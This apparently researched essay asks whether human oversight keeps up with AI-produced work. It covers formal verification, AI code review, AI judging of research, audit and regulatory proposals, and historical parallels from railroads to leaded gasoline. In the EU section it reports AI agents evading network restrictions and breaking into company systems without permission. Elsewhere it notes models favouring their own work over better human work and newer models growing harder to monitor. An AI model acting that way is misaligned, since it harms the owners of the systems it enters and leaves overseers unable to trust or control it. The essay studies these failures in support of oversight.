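According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, let some inputs overwrite memory.

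According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries cover only 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and assume that the computer behaves like the project's model of a particular processor and operating system. They also show little about whether a library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph black would pass if it never crashed. The seL4 proof covered much more of what the software was supposed to do, so its 20 person-years are not a fair comparison for the work on a single library. Still, attackers often exploit the kind of memory error that these proofs rule out, and no team of human reviewers could have ruled it out for so much code.

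### Checking a 15,000-page proof

AI has also begun to clear a backlog of human work that was too long for anyone to check thoroughly. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and mathematicians' proof that they had found them all filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to translate that proof into Lean. The translation took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about four years to read them.

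Most of the problems the work exposed in the published articles were minor, such as errors in tables. But 34 were more serious, and the team had to resolve each of them. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a fault in one published argument for the theorem and used a different argument. The classification held up, but experts had relied for decades on articles with gaps that nobody had fully documented.

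In this project, AI increased both the amount of work and the capacity to check it. The 43.1 million lines did not add to the burden on reviewers because Lean checked every step. People still had to confirm that the definitions and the final statement meant what mathematicians mean by them, but these are a tiny fraction of the lines.

### Deciding what to prove

The railroad's specification required that no section of track ever contain two trains. Software that never let any train move would satisfy it. The specification needs another requirement, such as that every train eventually reaches its destination, and a person has to notice that this requirement is missing.

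The model can be wrong too. If it leaves out the possibility that a train separates, even a correct proof would not rule out an accident like the one at Armagh in 1889, when loose carriages rolled backward down a hill.

Real software has failed in this way. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs.

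Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They describe how Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude translate some of the company's software into Lean and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider this a very good way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the software is now correct. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to emphasize the need for expertise, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* also reports that writing the definitions and assumptions was harder than producing the proofs.

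Succinct made its specifications easier to judge by placing each theorem in Lean beside the English version from its research paper, so that readers could compare them line by line. The exercise revealed an error in 30 pages of mathematics, where the company had claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee than it had achieved. When Anthropic produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it compared the statement it had proved with the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. Mathematicians had already agreed on what that theorem should say, but most companies have no such reference for what their software is supposed to do.

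Formal verification reduces human work most when the goal is short and stable, such as "this program never crashes" or "this code follows the published standard for compressing files." It helps much less with questions such as whether a new training method makes an AI model more honest, because nobody has defined honesty exactly enough for a proof.

### Automated review without proofs

In most automated review, an AI system reads the work and gives an opinion rather than a proof. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests in open-source projects that use AI-written code. It compared those that received comments only from review software with those that received comments only from people.

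| Reviewers who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only software | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

These figures do not show that software is worse at finding mistakes. A good reviewer should stop bad changes, so a low merge rate could be a sign of careful review. People also probably comment on the changes they want and ignore the rest, which would leave software as the only reviewer of changes that were never going to be merged.

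The content of the comments is better evidence. In the 98 pull requests that closed after comments from software alone, the researchers counted the comments that raised something important, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. In 60 percent of these pull requests, at most 30 percent of the comments raised such a problem. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis in which programmers acted on 60 percent of human comments but on only 1 to 19 percent of comments from review software, depending on the tool. Many trivial comments use up programmers' attention, and they may stop reading before the software finds something serious.

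The study identified useful comments partly by keywords, so it may have missed some. Its data also come from 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so current tools may produce far fewer trivial comments.

But better models are not automatically better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would do at least this well on a test of this length about once in 25 attempts, so even the best model's result is only weak evidence of skill. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models at most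 other tasks, scored below chance.

The question is hard for people too, since they disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time. Research proposals are a difficult case because it may take years to learn which was better. In Catalini and colleagues' model, that delay makes them expensive for people to verify. The delay probably also makes it hard for AI to learn to judge them, because there are few clear outcomes to learn from.

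Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A company that used such a model to review code or analysis the model had produced would approve too much of it. If the model also compared AI proposals with human ones, it could discard the better human ideas, and managers might conclude that people no longer had much to contribute.

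### Where AI improved alignment

AI has done much better on safety problems that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten such problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

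This is more encouraging than a good score on a review test, because it could reduce the demand for oversight: the less often models deceive people, the less their work needs checking. The result also fits with the failure on TASTE. An agent that can measure deception can try many methods and keep those that improve the score, without needing good judgment about which idea is most promising. An agent choosing between research proposals has no such score, so it has to rely on its judgment.

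The small models may not be representative of the largest ones, and someone had to define and measure each failure before the agents could work on it. A method might also reduce the kinds of deception being measured but not others. The agents' success therefore depends on the quality of the measurements, much as a proof depends on its specification.

### Mistakes that the worker and the checker share

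Checking is most valuable when the checker fails for different reasons than the worker. Suppose AI agents make 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and an AI checker catches 90 percent of the mistakes it can recognize. If it can recognize all 100, ten remain, and a second checker that catches 90 percent of those leaves one.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the agents and both checkers share, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Neither checker will ever catch these:

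mistakes left = shared mistakes + other mistakes × 0.1^(number of checks)

| Shared mistakes, out of 100 | Left after one check | Left after two checks | Left after ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 40 | 46 | 41 | 40 |

With 40 shared mistakes, the first check finds 54 and the second finds about five more. A manager who saw those results would reasonably conclude that almost nothing was left, though 41 mistakes remained. This is the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues describe. They assume that the overlap is large without measuring it, and the table shows that the number of mistakes left depends heavily on its size. With 10 shared mistakes, two checks remove almost nine-tenths of the total.

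A second listener might have caught the dispatcher's error before the Canaan collision, and a check by a different AI model may help in the same way. But Chowdhury and colleagues note that review software often checks code written by an agent from the same provider, and even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. It is safer to use checks that do not depend on an AI system's opinion of whether the work looks right, such as tests that run the code, experiments repeated from scratch, or proof checkers.

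People can also recheck a random sample of tasks to find out whether the AI checkers are missing mistakes. With 41 mistakes left among 1,000 tasks, a sample of 100 would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one. But whoever rechecks the sample must be able to recognize a mistake that several AI systems have missed, which requires experience that junior employees may no longer be getting.

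## Are governments and outside auditors moving faster with AI?

Companies choose how many of these checks to run, and outsiders usually cannot tell how well they work. European governments have responded much faster than American governments did with railroads. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought this kind of AI into wide use, in November 2022. By August 2026 a European regulator could demand information from the developers of the most advanced models, test the models and fine the companies. Americans waited about seventy years for effective federal control of railroad rates. The United States has so far relied mostly on AI companies' promises.

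### What Europe can enforce

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Until then it held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and these remain its preferred first step.

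If talks with a developer fail, the EU AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in sales could owe up to €1.2 billion. By comparison, a railroad that broke the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 owed $100 per violation.

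The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It already had serious incidents to ask about. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and testing, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission.

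OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information in late November.

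Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the models involved had not been released to the public, so rules that apply only on release would not cover them. This matters because companies use their most capable models for their own research before anyone else can.

The office also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarizes, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results. American railroad regulators had the same difficulty with companies' accident reports before 1910.

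### A postponement and a ban

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed other parts of the act. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The postponed rules include a requirement to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do.

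The deadline was postponed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. But most systems on the market by the new deadline will have to comply only if their developers substantially modify them afterward. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible.

Sixteen months is also a long time in AI. Anthropic estimates that in six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it.

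The same amendment banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Legislators could act quickly because the harm was easy to describe and few people would defend it. On December 3, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge the ban.

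### Promises in Washington

An executive order of June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump put off signing the 90-day draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

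On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each promised to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
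2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards for them to apply. Because these are the companies' own standards, a company might pass an audit only because its standards are lenient. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for completing an audit.

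Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. A White House task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports, and one of its leaders is building a system to receive them. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI.

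Voluntary arrangements can still develop into stronger oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banks agreed to supervision among themselves before the law required it. But the study covers mechanisms that became well known and probably omits voluntary schemes that failed, so it cannot show how likely the accord is to develop in the same way. The accord does mention that its measures might eventually become law.

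Congress would have to write that law. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, much as the early Interstate Commerce Commission needed a court to enforce its orders. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

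Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. That may make a stronger law more likely, but bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

### What an auditor would need to see

Suppose OpenAI had asked an outside auditor in June 2026 whether its agents were staying inside their test environments. Testing the company's public models would have revealed little, because the trouble was in internal training and testing. Written policies would have described only what the agents were supposed to do. The auditor would have needed the network records that showed the unauthorized traffic, and the test environment's code to see how it got through. Interviews with the engineers who had noticed the traffic in May might have revealed why nobody had pursued it. Someone would then have needed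 the authority to stop the agents until the company had an explanation.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Brundage and colleagues (2026) that would provide much of this access. The proposal defines four AI assurance levels (AALs), from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would spend months inside a company, examine its systems and its safety and security processes, and interview staff about how those processes work.

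Existing arrangements generally offer less:

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international certificate that Anthropic and OpenAI hold | Whether management processes exist | Refuse the certificate |
| AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators | Models, data and documents | Report it |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Report it to the board committee |
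| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code | Require changes and impose fines |

AEF-1 does not require access to a company's code, development process or staff, so an evaluator could have met the standard and still missed everything that mattered in the example. The accord's auditors might see more, depending on what each company agrees to show them.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment. Anthropic has already let METR see evidence that it would not let METR publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, however, that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Companies also choose and usually pay their auditors, the arrangement that gave Arthur Andersen a reason not to offend Enron. The accord's board committee resembles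 the remedy Congress adopted in 2002, except that no law requires it and no public body inspects the auditors.

Older systems of supervision have not filled the gap. US bank regulators expect banks to document and monitor the statistical models they rely on, but the regulators' revised 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Making people explain the work

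Even an auditor who sees every file may not learn whether anyone at the company understands them. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff must explain AI-produced work to an independent examiner before development can continue.

The auditor picks a contribution, such as a new dataset, an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution may include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agents running at once, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. After studying the work, the auditor questions the people responsible, who must answer without using AI.

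If a team's agents build a filter to remove low-quality text from training data, the team must thoroughly understand the filter's design, what the code does and how the agents produced it. It must also know the test results and their analysis well. It does not have to explain exactly why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. One member may know the code and another the tests, as long as together they cover everything important.

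If the auditor asks why the filter removes most medical articles and nobody knows, the team fails the audit. The team must then stop developing the filter, and the company cannot release any model that depends on it, until the team corrects the problem. The team can appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

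Knowing that an audit is possible could also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. A recent randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin makes the need for such audits clearer. Programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well than those who learned without it, and on average were not significantly faster.

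A team could explain its filter clearly and still share a mistaken belief about what good training data looks like. Staff might also rehearse answers to likely questions, and auditors would need enough expertise to notice. A harder problem is that a company would have to agree in advance to stop profitable work if an outsider was dissatisfied. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published system for auditing advanced AI developers that includes this requirement. The pause would also have to cover internal use, because an audit that applied only to public releases would miss a model the company was already using to build the next one.

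### Agencies with fewer experts

If Congress creates stronger rules, someone in the government will have to enforce them. Caputo describes American agencies losing expert staff and independence just as they begin to rely on AI. The executive branch has ordered large staff reductions and reclassified some career officials to make them easier to dismiss. Meanwhile, federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

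In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Members of an AI commission modeled on the Interstate Commerce Commission might therefore have little protection, even with fixed terms, if they angered an administration that favored the industry.

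One argument for the change is that voters can hold a president responsible for a bad decision more easily than they can an independent commissioner, and Caputo agrees that agencies had become too hard for the public to understand. Independence also did not protect the railroad commission in the 1890s, when courts decided that Congress had never clearly given it power over future rates. Now that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law, a similar ruling is more likely, because Congress would need to spell out a new AI agency's powers in a law about a technology that keeps changing.

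Caputo hopes that courts and legislators can use AI to search an agency's records and question its assumptions, which would make complicated decisions easier to oversee. He would give more deference to agencies that audit their own AI tools against set standards. But an agency needs people who can tell when the AI is wrong, and it will have trouble finding them if it has just dismissed its experts.

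### Slowing down

Governments and companies could also narrow the gap by slowing the work that needs checking. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to people who did not want to slow down yet.

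In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

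According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to benefit themselves. The charge deserves attention because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and because the bill that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the main rival bill. But the November plan would let the government stop the leading companies' own training, which they would be unlikely to request if they only wanted to burden competitors. The plan's effect would depend on whether the government could use that power in practice, or would first have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent.

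Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

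In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay does not bind its competitors. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off. It also does not measure the security work that Anthropic completes during the delay, which could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

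A short pause does little to close a large gap in review, even if the need for review stops growing entirely. Suppose an organization does 51 percent of the review it needs, and that need grows 50 percent a year while capacity grows 20 percent. If the need stopped growing for six weeks while capacity kept growing, the share reviewed would rise to about 52 percent, then fall back to 51 percent about five weeks after the need started growing again.

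A wait that applied to every new model would slow progress more. If a company built a much stronger model every six months and made no progress during a 75-day wait each time, the cycle would lengthen to about eight and a half months and progress would slow by almost 30 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with their older models. A law could impose the wait on every American developer, so that no company would fall behind domestic rivals by complying. But it would not bind developers in China, and Amodei considers the broader forms of international agreement unlikely.

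## How far do these histories support a forecast for AI?

Oversight eventually improved in most of the American cases described so far, but the wait ranged from about five years to more than eighty. The table gives the approximate length of the three delays in years. Counting starts in 1835 for railroads, 1850 for telegraphs, 1900 for the sale of manufacturers' shares to the public and 1920 for General Motors. Where a remedy existed before people agreed they needed it, the adoption delay includes only the years after that agreement, so that the three delays add up to the whole wait.

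| Gap | Recognition | Invention | Adoption | What closed it | Who bore the cost meanwhile | Did it reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of trains | 19 | 0–3 | 10–15, at large companies | Divisions, timetables, daily reports | Owners, passengers, crews | In part, as companies shared cars and tracks |
| Changing trains' orders safely | 19 | 30 | Over 8 | Duplicate orders, read-backs, common rules | Passengers, crews, owners | It never fully closed |
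| Stopping passenger trains | 36 | 0 | 6 | Air brakes | Passengers, crews | No |
| Coupling and braking freight cars | 56 | 0 | 9 | Standard equipment and a federal deadline | Brakemen | No, but trainmen's work stayed dangerous |
| Railroad rates | 52 | 19 | 0 | Power over rates, uniform accounts | Farmers, merchants | Yes, when the regulator began to shield railroads from trucks |
| Telegraph rates | 60 | 0 | 24 | A separate federal commission | Customers | Telephones replaced telegraphs |
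| General Motors' inventories | 0 | 1 | 4 | Forecasts, dealers' reports | Owners, then workers | Once, in 1924 |
| Companies' published accounts | 30 | 0 | Under 5 | Compulsory audits, a regulator | Investors | Yes, in 1938 and 2001 |

Some of these dates are debatable. For example, dating general agreement about railroad rates to the state laws of the 1870s would move at least ten years from the recognition period to the invention period.

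Recognition took the longest in six of the eight rows, and in half of them a workable remedy already existed by the time most people agreed they needed one. For AI, the longest delay could instead be invention. The European Union passed its AI Act within two years of ChatGPT's release, and many employees of AI companies have asked for tools to pace development, but nobody has a reliable way to judge, for instance, whether a new training method makes a model more honest.

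### Who paid for the delay?

One explanation for the differences is that control returns quickly when its absence costs owners money, and slowly when its absence harms workers or the public. The total times fit this fairly well. Large railroads took 29 to 37 years to learn to keep track of their trains, and General Motors took five to bring its inventories under control. Brakemen waited about 65 years for safer equipment, shippers waited about 71 for effective control of rates, and telegraph customers waited 84 for a regulator that had time to deal with their industry.

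However, a manager can change a company's procedures by giving an order, while public oversight usually requires a law, so it would probably take longer even if everyone suffered equally. Comparisons within one industry are better evidence. Air brakes reached passenger trains long before freight trains, and a passenger train wreck cost a railroad far more than a brakeman's death did. Part of the delay was technical, since long freight trains were harder to brake smoothly. The 1908 law is a cleaner test because it made workers' deaths about ten times as expensive while the industry stayed the same. Death rates at large railroads soon began to fall.

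Several cases do not fit the pattern that oversight improves faster when owners bear the losses. Collisions destroyed the owners' locomotives as well as killing people, yet railroads took thirty years to work out a safe way of changing a train's orders. Du Pont went decades without using its telegraph to stop its agents from cutting prices. In both cases managers had a reason to act but did not know how. Brakes are an exception in the other direction, since passengers suffered most from bad ones but got better ones within six years of the Revere collision, because the public was angry and the railroad had paid heavily.

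Investors are the most instructive exception. They legally owned the companies whose accounts misled them, but waited about thirty years for compulsory audits because they could neither see the books nor give orders. The hypothesis therefore works better if it refers to the people who run a company, who fix a problem sooner when it harms them personally. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) finds something similar in three recent books that draw lessons for AI from earlier technologies. All three show a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest", meaning that the people best able to govern AI are not the ones with most reason to do it.

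### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats alarmed Congress before railroads did. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first commercially successful steamboat to 1807 and the first deadly boiler explosion to 1816. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept up steam during stops to save time, and the water could fall so low that the fire weakened the exposed metal.

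Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that boatmen knew low water in a boiler was dangerous but didn't know why. One popular theory held that the water turned into hydrogen and exploded. After an explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the theory. The institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies. Many boatmen probably didn't learn of it until 1849, when the commissioner of patents included long extracts in a report that had 10,000 copies printed.

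Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, soon after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and a second in 1852.

| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | Local federal judges | A new federal inspection service |
| Who paid them | The boat's owner, $5 per inspection | The government |
| What they had to test | Nothing specific | Each boiler, every year, at one and a half times its working pressure |
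| Rules for crews | Manslaughter charges for negligent deaths | Licenses for engineers and pilots |
| Measured effect on explosions | None | About 63 percent fewer than the earlier trend predicted |

Under the 1838 law, an inspector's whole income came from the people he inspected. The U.S. Congress also told him to inspect a boat only "when called upon for that purpose", so a strict inspector could expect less work. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not find most weaknesses in a boiler just by looking at it.

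In the 1852 test, the inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure, so the result did not depend on his eyesight. A boiler meant to work at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. If it failed, it leaked or cracked without much violence, because water, unlike steam, barely expands when the pressure drops. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the work. The U.S. Congress also gave them leverage by denying papers to any passenger steamboat that had not complied.

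Whether oversight was failing before 1852 depends on whether it is judged by the risk per mile traveled or by total explosions and deaths. Langlois and colleagues found that the average rate of steamboat explosions on the western rivers, per million miles traveled by passengers and crew, was 80 percent lower in 1847–1851 than in 1825–1829, mostly because builders and crews kept making small improvements. But travel grew so much that, by the same figures, explosions rose from four in 1825 to 16 in 1850, and deaths rose from 30 to 256.

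To estimate the effect of the 1852 law, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened. Explosions fell below the projection in every year from 1853 to 1860. In 1860, six explosions killed 111 people, although travel had grown by about 70 percent since 1850. Some of the drop may be due to an independent pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was docked, which had spread in the years just before the law. But the researchers found no significant drop when they assumed that the change began in 1848 or 1850, so the timing is evidence that the law had an effect.

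Steamboat owners lost their boats when boilers exploded, and western owners wanted better inspection, as long as the government paid for it. They also persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Boats without passengers stayed under the weak 1838 system for many years, which left their crews less protected. The new inspection service also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced on the western rivers.

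The main improvements in 1852 were a specific test and an inspector who did not depend on the owner for his pay. The White House accord on AI so far provides neither, since the companies will write the standards and hire the auditors.

### Leaded gasoline and asbestos

A boiler explosion is sudden and has an obvious cause. Oversight has had more trouble with products that harm people slowly.

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Other additives also worked, and lead was not the best of them, but it was cheap. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *Ethyl* that scientists at several universities warned the company about the danger before it began selling leaded gasoline in February 1923. The Public Health Service also asked whether leaded gasoline might be a serious menace. The company replied that it had considered the problem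 but had no experimental data.

In October 1924, lead vapor at a New Jersey refinery made workers violently insane and killed at least five. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline, and the United States Public Health Service held a conference the following May. Its *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) open, after officials' remarks, with a history of the lead additive by Charles Kettering of General Motors. The industry argued that it had no alternative to lead, although its own researchers had found several. In 1926 the service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public.

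For most of the next fifty years, about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead. Leaded gasoline stayed on the American market until 1986. The Nation (2000) estimated that gasoline exposed about 68 million young children to toxic levels of lead between 1927 and 1987. The expert committee of 1926 had asked for further studies funded by Congress, but The Nation notes that nobody ever funded them.

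With leaded gasoline, the delay in recognizing harm nearly ended in 1925 and then began again. Chesterman describes the technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma that controlling a technology is easy early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify control, and difficult later, when the harms are clear. Leaded gasoline fits the second half better than the first. In 1923, when the industry could still have chosen another additive, physicians had already known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Some of the remaining ignorance was deliberate. General Motors had a contract with the Bureau of Mines that let the company control the results of the bureau's safety experiments and the timing of their release.

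Oversight of asbestos took even longer. A century passed between the British factory inspector's warning and the decision to ban white asbestos. Britain required factories to limit the dust from 1931, but that didn't protect the builders and dockworkers who handled asbestos elsewhere. Some of the cancers it causes appear decades after exposure, so people keep falling ill for a generation after even a perfect ban. Harm per year is therefore a very late signal of whether oversight is working.

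Both products fit the cost-bearer hypothesis, since the companies earned the profits while workers and strangers fell ill. They also suggest that the visibility of the harm matters as much as money. Railroads changed their brakes within a few years of the Revere accident, partly because it was obvious what had killed the passengers.

### Histories of mastery

Leaded gasoline also shows how a failure can be forgotten. When lawyers fought over a ban in 1974, none of them knew about the debate of the 1920s. In 1984 *The New York Times* described Chicago's ban as the first of its kind, although it had reported on bans sixty years earlier. Kovarik found that American historians had treated the invention as a heroic episode, so anyone looking for lessons in their work would have learned about persistent researchers and a better fuel, not about the failure.

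Histories can overstate how often oversight catches up with new technologies if they leave out more of the failures than the successes. This is a form of survivorship bias. Suppose oversight catches up with six technologies out of ten, and historians describe all six successes but only one of the four failures. A reader would count six successes in seven cases, or 86 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent.

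Chandler's evidence comes from companies that survived. The historian Richard John explains in *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents* that Chandler surveyed every American industrial company with assets of more than $20 million in 1917. A company that had lost control of its operations and collapsed in 1895 could not be in the sample. Langlois (2003) writes in *Chandler in a Larger Frame* that some readers, and possibly Chandler himself, saw the rise of large companies as a triumph. When *The Visible Hand* appeared in 1977, these companies had been dominant for nearly a century.

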